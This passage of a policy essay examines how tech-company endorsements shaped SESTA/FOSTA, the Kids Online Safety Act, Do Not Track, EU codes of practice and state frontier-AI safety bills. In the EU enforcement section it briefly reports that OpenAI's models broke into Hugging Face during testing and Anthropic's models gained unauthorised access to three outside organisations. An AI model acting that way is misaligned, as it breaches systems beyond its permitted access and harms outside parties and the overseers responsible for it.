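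The companies that changed SESTA were the ones that had opposed it. By backing SESTA, Oracle and IBM gave its sponsors evidence that the technology industry was divided, but there is no sign that either company asked for different wording. Because the Internet Association had not yet backed the bill, it could offer its support, and it got a narrower bill in return.

Early in 2018, Congress merged SESTA with a House bill, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The Senate passed the combined bill 97 to 2. Given that margin, it might well have passed without the association's endorsement, though perhaps later or with harsher terms.

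### Whether FOSTA made anyone safer

Federal agents seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. They used powers they already had, which suggests that prosecutors did not need a new law to pursue the worst offender.

Congress had told its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check how prosecutors and victims used the part of FOSTA that created a new crime. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) counted at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who ran websites for commercial sex. Prosecutors charged the new crime in only one of them, in June 2020. No court had ordered restitution for victims under that part of the law. One person had sued for damages under it, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2021. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older statutes had worked well for them. Gretta Goodwin,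 who directed the GAO study, said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be too early to call the law useless. She noted that its maximum sentence of 25 years was longer than those for the money-laundering and racketeering charges that prosecutors often used.

A law can also work by deterrence, which a count of prosecutions doesn't measure. Craigslist closed its personal ads within two days of the Senate vote, and other sites removed sections or tightened their rules. Any traffickers who had depended on those sites lost a way to find customers.

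But GAO found that after April 2018, many of the people who ran these sites moved them overseas, while advertisers spread across smaller sites and social media. That made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence, although supporters had presented FOSTA as a tool for investigators, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). GAO attributed these changes to FOSTA and the Backpage seizure together, so its findings can't show how much the law did by itself.

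Sex workers had warned during the debate that losing these websites would put them in danger. According to Brookings, later studies suggested that they were probably right, because people who could no longer advertise online went to work on the street in dangerous conditions. *Erased* (2020), one of those studies, came from Hacking//Hustling, a group run by sex workers. About 72% of the 98 people who answered its online survey said the law had made their income less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers recruited by a campaigning group, and they too lost Backpage at the same time, so the survey is better evidence that some people were hurt than of how many were.

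GAO's count left out another part of FOSTA, which lets victims use an older trafficking law to sue websites despite Section 230. The wording that won over the Internet Association affected these suits. In October 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Reddit over child sexual abuse images that users had posted. The court held that victims had to show that Reddit itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking, and that ignoring it was not enough. This requirement protects sites from paying for crimes they didn't know about, as the association wanted, but also makes it harder for victims to win. There is no good evidence that FOSTA reduced trafficking. The evidence that it harmed sex workers is imperfect but stronger.

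### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal tried again in 2022, this time with Senator Marsha Blackburn. Their Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) covers platform design. It would require platforms to let children and parents turn off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, and opt out of algorithmic recommendations. Its most disputed provision, a "duty of care", would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in their design to reduce a list of harms to minors. According to CT Mirror, these include certain mental health disorders, substance use disorders, and physical and sexual abuse.

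NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, opposed KOSA, arguing that the bill would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech and lead sites to collect more data to check users' ages. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was also a member but endorsed the bill in January 2024. Microsoft and X soon did the same, and other companies with very different interests endorsed it later.

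| Company | First public support | What it stood to lose | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | January 2024 | A lot, since teenagers are a large part of its audience | Goodwill while families were suing it over drug sales on Snapchat |
| Microsoft | January 2024 | Some changes to Xbox and other games | Rules that weigh more on Meta and Google |
| X | January 2024 | Little, since it said under 1% of its US users were aged 13 to 17 | Influence over the bill's wording on speech |
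| Apple | May 2025 | Little, since it runs no large social network | A law that puts the main duties on social apps, while Meta wanted app stores to check ages |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Little, since separate bills deal with chatbots | Goodwill while families were suing it over ChatGPT |
| Meta | June 2026 | The most, through Instagram and Facebook | A federal block on state AI laws, and age checks by Apple's and Google's app stores |

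Snap's endorsement is the most persuasive of these, because the bill would apply directly to its main product. In Apple's letter to the sponsors, its lobbyist Powderly (2025) praised KOSA's privacy provisions and asked for no changes. X has broken with the industry in favor of both stricter and looser rules. Eight months before it backed KOSA, when it was still called Twitter, it left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation.

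The sponsors changed the duty of care several times, mostly to answer critics worried about speech. Some LGBTQ groups feared that conservative state officials would use it to force material about gay and transgender people off the internet. In February 2024 the sponsors removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty and tied it more closely to design features. Several of those groups then dropped their opposition. The sponsors announced the new text and the support of more than 60 Senate co-sponsors at the same time, according to *Kids online safety act new senate support*. Two weeks earlier, the heads of Snap and X had backed the bill at a televised hearing, but bereaved parents had been lobbying senators for much longer. The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024.

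House leaders did not bring the Kids Online Safety Act to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise worried that it would lead to censorship. X then worked with the sponsors on a new draft, and its owner Elon Musk endorsed the bill. Deseret News (2025), citing the Washington Post, reported that lawmakers had hoped such endorsements would win over more Republican leaders. The endorsements did not change Johnson's position. The version the sponsors introduced in May 2025 bars the government from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of speech that the First Amendment protects, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. X is the only early endorser known to have helped write the text, as reported in *The Kids Online Safety Act is back*.

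It is hard to say whether that clause solves the problem. Kate Ruane of CDT told The Record, in *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*, that KOSA would let the government "create incentives for censorship". A platform that fears a large fine over eating disorders can reduce its risk by removing everything on the subject, including advice on recovery, without any official asking it to. Blumenthal answers that the bill regulates design and is neutral about content. The two sides disagree about whether design and content can be separated. Endless scrolling probably does little harm when the posts are recipes but may do a great deal when they praise starvation, so a regulator who blames the scrolling in the second case is arguably judging the posts.

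### Meta's price for supporting KOSA

Meta had more to lose than the other companies and spent the most on lobbying, $26.3 million in 2025. According to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026), Meta helped derail the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024. The bill's sponsors used the other companies' support to isolate Meta. When OpenAI endorsed the bill, Senator Blumenthal said in a release from Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), that almost nobody still opposed it except Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his lobbyists.

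Meta gave up its opposition a month later. By then the White House was offering to support KOSA in exchange for a block on state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Meta had lobbied for such a block and for age checks by app stores. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), it had also proposed wording that would make online companies immune from state-law claims over children's safety. Meta faced thousands of such claims at the time. Blackburn's office said it would never consider such wording. Like the Internet Association in 2017, Meta was trying to trade its opposition for a better law, but it asked for much more.

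Critics of KOSA saw Meta's switch to supporting the bill as a bad sign. In Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), the digital-rights group's director, Evan Greer, said more big technology companies now supported the bill than opposed it, because it didn't affect their business of collecting data. That doesn't explain Meta's early resistance well, since companies don't usually spend years fighting a bill that wouldn't hurt them. Meta itself argued that a law would also bind its competitors. An official repeated this argument in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars and change its products to settle claims by US states that Facebook and Instagram harmed children.

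Yet the House still did not accept the duty of care. On 29 June it voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a package that includes a version of KOSA without the duty. That version would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Opponents quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) consider this standard too weak. Later that summer the Senate Commerce Committee approved the version with the duty by voice vote. The chambers had moved closer on other points. The House dropped its plan to override stricter state laws on children's safety and agreed to hold platforms responsible for what they should know about a user's age as well as what they do know.

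Hagen (2026) reported in *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* that advocates were still pressing for a final vote in October. Blackburn is leaving the Senate after running for governor of Tennessee, according to IAPP, and both versions of KOSA will lapse in early January unless the two chambers agree on one. Google still opposed KOSA in May 2025 and is not known to have changed sides, so company opposition may explain part of the deadlock. But House leaders continued to object to the duty of care after Meta's public opposition ended. SESTA had no opponents as senior as House leaders left once the Internet Association changed sides.

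Company support can help a bill pass, but it is poor evidence that the law will make people safer, since companies endorse bills for reasons that have little to do with safety. Researchers may be able to study the likely effects of KOSA before it becomes law. The Meta official said the settlement was meant to lead to "basically the same place" as the bill, and it binds only Meta, so researchers could compare what happens to teenagers on Instagram with what happens on apps that haven't made the same changes. Such a comparison was harder with FOSTA because Congress changed the rules for every website at once, in the same week that the largest site it targeted disappeared.

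## What happens to a voluntary code when one company stays out or goes further?

A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it, whereas the Kids Online Safety Act, if Congress passes it, will bind Google as well as the companies that endorsed it. When one company stays out of a code or goes further than the others agreed, the rest have to decide whether the code is still worth keeping. Do Not Track, a privacy setting in web browsers, collapsed after Microsoft went further than its partners wanted. Two European codes, one on disinformation and one on AI models, survived refusals by X, Meta and xAI.

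### Do Not Track

Advertising networks follow people from one website to another, mostly with cookies, small files that let a network recognise the same browser again. Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked the networks to stop. When it was on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sent to a website. "DNT: 0" meant the user accepted tracking, and a request with neither line meant the user hadn't chosen. The signal didn't block tracking, so it worked only if the companies receiving it agreed to obey it.

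The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, called for such a setting in December 2010. Mozilla built it into Firefox a few months later, and Microsoft and Apple soon added it to their browsers. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up a working group of browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates to agree on how companies should respond to the signal.

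At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade associations, said its members would honour the signal by the end of the year. Companies that delivered nearly 90% of the ads based on people's browsing backed the promise, including Google, Yahoo and Microsoft itself. The FTC couldn't make anyone join, but it could sue for deception any company that made the promise publicly and then broke it. The promise applied only if users switched the setting on deliberately after reading what it did, and companies could still collect data for purposes such as market research.

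On 31 May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The argument for this stricter approach is that most people never change their settings, so a protection that is off by default helps few of them. Microsoft also had less to lose than Google, which made most of its money from advertising. In July, Microsoft wrote off $6.2 billion, mostly on an online advertising company it had bought five years earlier.

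The advertisers had a reasonable complaint. If every copy of a browser sends the same signal, a website learns nothing about what any particular user wants. Internet Explorer had roughly 40% of the American market, so honouring its signal would have greatly reduced the targeted advertising that paid for free websites. The working group agreed with them about defaults, and its draft soon required a deliberate choice by the user. Microsoft responded in August by showing the setting during Windows 8 setup, but anyone who accepted the recommended settings still got Do Not Track. On 9 October the DAA announced that its members did not have to honour a signal that a browser maker had switched on. Later that month, Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10.

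The talks continued for another year. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal for what the signal should mean, and in September the DAA withdrew. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

Microsoft's decision to switch the setting on by default doesn't seem to fully explain why the agreement failed, though the timing suggests it was the cause. Three months earlier, the DAA had made it a condition that users choose the setting themselves. But websites can see which browser is sending a request, so advertisers could have ignored the setting in Internet Explorer and still honoured it in Firefox, where it was off by default and more than a tenth of American users had turned it on. Apart from a few companies such as Twitter, they didn't, even after Microsoft stopped switching it on by default in 2015.

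The negotiators had also never agreed on what counted as tracking, and they would have fought over it whatever Microsoft did. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting browsing data from people who sent the signal. Advertisers offered to stop using the data to target ads but wanted to keep collecting much of it.

Microsoft probably destroyed a weaker deal, in which advertisers would have stopped targeting the minority of people who asked them to. That deal would have cost advertisers much more once a leading browser sent the request for all its users. There is little sign that advertisers would have accepted the stronger deal that privacy groups wanted, even without Internet Explorer 10.

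### X leaves the disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018, and its signatories agreed a much longer version in June 2022. Each company could choose which of the 44 commitments to take on, including stopping disinformation sites from earning advertising money, keeping public archives of political ads, giving researchers data and working with fact-checkers. Twitter signed four months before Elon Musk bought it. In February 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, criticised Twitter's first progress report for its lack of data. In May Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, announced that the company had left the code and warned that it would still be held to account.

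Musk generally objects that such arrangements let governments press platforms to remove lawful speech. He prefers Community Notes, a system on X in which users write corrections and the site shows those that people with differing views rate as helpful. Other companies have since moved partly toward his position. In January 2025, Meta dropped its American fact-checkers for a similar system, and Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, although the code asked for them.

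Breton could be dismissive because the Digital Services Act (DSA) was about to bind the largest platforms whether or not they had signed the code. Since August 2023 it has required them to assess and reduce risks such as the manipulation of elections, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed, and that none of the early ones brought a fine within a year. Staying in the code did not protect TikTok or Meta from proceedings.

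In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million after finding that its blue check marks misled users about who was genuine, its ad archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The code also covers ad archives and researchers' access, but the fine was for breaking the DSA. On the day it fined X, the Commission closed a similar case about TikTok's ad archive without a fine because TikTok had agreed to make changes. X appealed. The part of the case closest to the code, on whether X does enough against disinformation, was still open after the fine. In January 2026 the Commission began a new investigation into sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

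The code survived and in July 2025 became a formal code of conduct under the DSA, so independent auditors check each year whether signatories keep their commitments. The DSA's preamble also lets the Commission count an unexplained refusal to join against a platform. But the prospect of an audit gives companies a reason to promise less, and several signatories had cut their commitments before the change. Google, for example, refused those on fact-checks.

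### Meta and xAI refuse parts of the EU's AI code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had a law behind it from the start. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, those able to do many different tasks, and signing the code is one way to show that a company meets them. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has three chapters:

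- Transparency, which includes a form for documenting each model.
- Copyright, which sets out how a company should respect the rights in material it trains on.
- Safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models and covers risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kaplan also said the code would hold back European companies that wanted to build on frontier models. Heads of European companies had made similar complaints and asked for more time.

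Kaplan did not name the measures he meant, but the copyright chapter is a plausible candidate. The Act requires companies to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, the code adds that companies should not crawl websites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent infringers. But a code that only repeated the Act would give companies no guidance. Google and the French lab Mistral both signed the code, even though Google also warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe and Mistral had joined a call to delay them.

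xAI signed the safety and security chapter alone. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were deeply harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety*. So xAI accepted more constraint than Meta and less than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only one chapter. The page still did not include Meta or the big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

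A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, but has to prove in some other way that it meets them. For signatories, the European Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code. It expects a company that hasn't signed to report its measures to the AI Office, which enforces these rules, and to explain why they are enough, for example with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's. Companies outside the code may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials know less about how they work. xAI is outside the code on transparency and copyright.

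This gives Kaplan's complaint some force. Lawyers who represent AI companies in the EU have noticed the same thing. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, officials still judge Meta by the code it rejected.

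In July 2026 Meta did sign a different code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, though Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned against overwhelming people with labels. More than 180 organisations had signed by the time the labelling rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Staying out of the labelling code would have been more trouble than staying out of the general-purpose code. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) explains that a company outside the labelling code has to satisfy separate authorities in different member states, whereas a company outside the general-purpose code deals with the AI Office.

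### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Meta took in $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate 3% of a year's revenue would be about $6.8 billion.

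The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received them but did not name the companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, questions about copyright went to companies that had not published a required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also got questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said officials had left some companies out because they were already in close contact with them.

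By that account, the Commission chose companies based on their behavior rather than on whether they had signed. Signing may still help indirectly, since signatories sit on a taskforce that the AI Office chairs and so have more chances to answer questions informally.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, are the only companies publicly known to have faced questions about particular incidents. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during security testing. Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but officials found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*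 (2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been and what they had changed.

That isn't evidence that signatories get harsher treatment, because those two companies had the incidents that worried officials most. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions incidents involving Meta's models, but the Commission hasn't said whether it asked Meta about them. The Commission may be privately applying the extra scrutiny it threatened for companies outside the code.

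The training-data summaries allow a better comparison because every company has to publish them and state on the official form whether it signed the code. Meta and xAI (now SpacexAI) both answered no. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers its Muse Spark model. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) dates from July, and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is an August update. The table compares their answers on copyright with the code's terms.

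| | Website owners who opt out of AI training | Pirate sites |
|---|---|---|
| The code's copyright chapter | Obey standard machine-readable opt-outs | Exclude sites that EU courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
| xAI, July | "Respects opt-out signals"; the only example is users of X | No mention |
| SpacexAI, August | Also follows instructions not to train on crawled web pages | Uses a US government list of pirate sites as "a signal" |
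| Meta, July | Says its crawlers respect standard web protocols and links to a page about them | No mention |

Ten days after enforcement began, SpacexAI moved closer to the chapter it had refused. It may not have done so out of fear of the AI Office, because it was releasing a new version of Grok that day and needed to update the summary anyway. Meta's answer gives little detail for a company that has to show it can comply without the code.

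Signatories' summaries are not much better. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave most of them a C for transparency in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It criticised Google for covering several models in one document and OpenAI for publishing nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol. No company had named the websites it crawled.

### What a law behind the code changes

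Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, is technically almost the same signal, but in California it has the legal backing that Do Not Track lacked. A group of privacy-minded companies and researchers launched it in 2020. The state's privacy law requires businesses to treat it as a request not to sell the user's data, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle charges that included ignoring it. Some browsers send it by default, as Internet Explorer 10 did with Do Not Track. Advertisers can still object to that default, but they can't escape the legal duty by leaving negotiations.

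The same difference helps explain why Meta's refusal didn't unravel the AI code. A signatory that followed Meta out would still have to obey the Act and would have more to prove. The prospect of enforcement also seems to influence companies more than signing does. Before the AI Office had its enforcement powers, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all failed to publish their training data summaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, although OpenAI and Google had signed the whole code. By the first week of enforcement, all three had published at least one.

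A law adds much less if officials can't enforce it well. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. According to the same report, the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Signing the code matters where the code goes beyond the Act. The code's safety chapter covers a model's development as well as its release, so OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to manage some risks that the Act may not cover. If Kaplan is right that the code goes far beyond the Act, Meta is free to ignore the parts that do. OpenAI and Anthropic could also free themselves from those parts, because the Commission lets any signatory withdraw at any time. The promises that labs made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 were weaker still,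 because no underlying law applied to a lab that dropped one.

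## Did Anthropic's support make state AI safety laws stronger or weaker?

The EU's code is based on the AI Act, but the United States has no comparable federal law, so state legislatures have written their own rules for frontier labs. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law since 2025, and a proposal in Massachusetts would go further than any of them. Trade associations have mostly opposed these bills or tried to narrow them, while Anthropic has been more supportive. A lab's support can help a bill pass, but it can also lead lawmakers to settle for a weak bill when they might have held out for a strong one. The drafts are public, so anyone can check what lawmakers removed and whether they did it before or after Anthropic took a position.

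### SB 1047, California's first attempt

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, protect it against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

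By July 2024 the bill also included a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write safety guidance. The state could sue a company over an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong. In a letter to the Assembly that month, Anthropic (2024) said it would not support this version but would support the bill if lawmakers made all the changes it proposed. It agreed that labs had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks, and that they should publish safety plans and be honest about them. But it didn't want officials judging those plans in a field with no established methods. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on a safety policy, and staff still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

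Anthropic wanted the law to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would decide what to put in its plan. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, a court could count the defect against the company when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued in its letter that nobody would blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on its laptop, but that a lab is different because it can train its model to refuse to help.

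Under this approach, labs could change their methods as they learned more, and officials wouldn't have to guess which methods worked. But deterrence is weakest for the largest disasters, because a lab that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to fear further damages. In most cases, the state would also have had to wait until people were hurt before acting, though Anthropic's version still let it act against imminent catastrophic risks.

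In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee made many of the changes. It dropped the new agency, narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm and removed the references to perjury. But it kept the audits, the duty on cloud companies to check who their large customers were, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Anthropic had wanted to extend that deadline to 15 days so that reporting wouldn't distract people dealing with an emergency.

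On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but wasn't certain. This was well short of endorsing the bill, but it broke with the other large labs. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that it could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with national security. Google and Meta had already objected. Meta worried that developers of open models would be liable for what other people did with them. Elon Musk said a few days later that California should probably pass the bill.

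California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was being used for something risky.

Anthropic hadn't raised either of these problems. It wanted the law to apply only to large developers, and its changes didn't alter that part of the bill. Newsom's veto message may not have given all his reasons, and he had also faced heavy lobbying from the industry. But Anthropic clearly weakened the text of SB 1047, and the bill still didn't become law.

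### The cuts to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured making companies disclose more about safety and having outsiders check their claims. Wiener used it to expand a narrower bill, SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for a year earlier.

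The bill got stronger at first. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. Lawmakers then removed the audits and much else before the final version of 5 September.

| | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 on 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
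| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which companies the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | Only the legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Theft of a model's weights | Company must report it | Company must report it only if someone dies or is injured |
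| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to a state office |
| People killed or seriously injured in a "catastrophic" incident | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change clearly made the bill stricter. The change on theft may matter more than its length suggests. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, the lab would not have to tell California until somebody got hurt, and by then the state could do much less about it. The new maximum penalty is also small for the companies it covers, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation.

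Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments, so its public support can't have led to the cuts to the bill, though the company may have asked for some of them in private (Anthropic, 2025). The committee wrote in September that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not say who had asked for what. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers made further changes. Anthropic was the only large frontier lab registered as a supporter. OpenAI, Google and Meta registered no position of their own, though Google and Meta belong to CCIA. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat labs that signed the EU's code as already meeting California's requirements.

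In their letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for asking for less detail in the safety plans, so they probably wanted that cut. They still thought $1 million was too much for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to fix violations, so they had presumably wanted a smaller penalty as well.

But they are unlikely to have asked for the higher revenue threshold. They complained that the bill exempted small developers, and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with a small team. Newsom's experts had given the same warning. Start-ups and their investors had more reason to want a higher threshold. Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies, which counts against critics' claim that it backs regulation to keep start-ups out of the market.

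Two of the changes match requests in Anthropic's letter on SB 1047. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and they excluded lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, much as Anthropic had wanted for military and intelligence work. Other companies may have wanted the same things. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for more detail about safety tests and for regulators who could update the rules, but did not ask for the audits to be restored. The cuts had just moved the bill away from both of the things it asked for. It is not publicly known who got the audits removed or whether Anthropic made its support conditional on any of the changes.

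Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic's endorsement let him cite a frontier lab that was willing to accept the law. But he also had a report from his own experts and a much milder bill, and either might have been enough for him to sign without the endorsement.

Anthropic's 2024 statements provide a good case against SB 53. In its August letter, Anthropic called three things essential: openness about safety plans, incentives to make the plans work, and as little unnecessary burden as possible. It warned that if the law required only openness, companies could announce very weak plans and face nothing more than public disapproval. SB 53 does fine companies that break their own plans, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. The law also left out the clause on liability for catastrophes that was the core of Anthropic's proposal.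 When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047, the previous year's bill, even though it had judged the amended version probably worth having.

The best argument for SB 53 is that it passed. Before it, a lab could drop its safety plan whenever a competitor did, and no Californian law specifically prohibited it from misleading the public about how it managed catastrophic risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that compulsory disclosure is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

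### New York removes its audits and Illinois keeps them

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the bill too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies, though Anthropic took no official position at the time. The sponsors replied that they had written the bill to cover only the largest developers.

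Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Negotiators also removed planned independent audits after months of talks heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of the final version.

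This is the clearest sign that the thin California law did some harm. Once SB 53 existed, Hochul could point to it as a working model milder than the bill she was considering, and companies could reasonably ask why New York needed anything different. Without SB 53, she might have signed something stronger, but she might also have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had done with SB 1047.

Illinois, by contrast, will require leading labs to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have followed their own published plans. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, although NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards for AI.

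The associations had a point about standards. Without them, an auditor can confirm that a lab kept its promise but can't judge whether the promise was adequate. Some promises are also too vague to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites a plan saying that a lab "may also solicit external expert input", which the lab would satisfy whatever it did. But Illinois gave auditors a year and a half to prepare, and the audits will probably push labs to keep better records.

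The audits that California dropped would have started in 2030, two years later than those in Illinois. The same large labs sell their models in both states, so they will face audits sooner than if SB 53 had passed intact and Illinois had done nothing. It's hard to credit this to Anthropic alone, because OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill too. Still, neither lab is known to have fought for New York's audits, while both backed the Illinois bill, which kept its audits despite the associations' opposition.

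### Independent evaluations in Massachusetts

OpenAI and Anthropic parted ways over Massachusetts. Just after midnight on 24 July 2026, the state Senate passed a $575.4 million economic development bill that included rules for frontier AI, as reported in Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The disputed part is an amendment, set out in Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that has three main requirements for large developers:

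- Publish a report at least every 180 days on the catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally if these are much more capable than the ones they have released.
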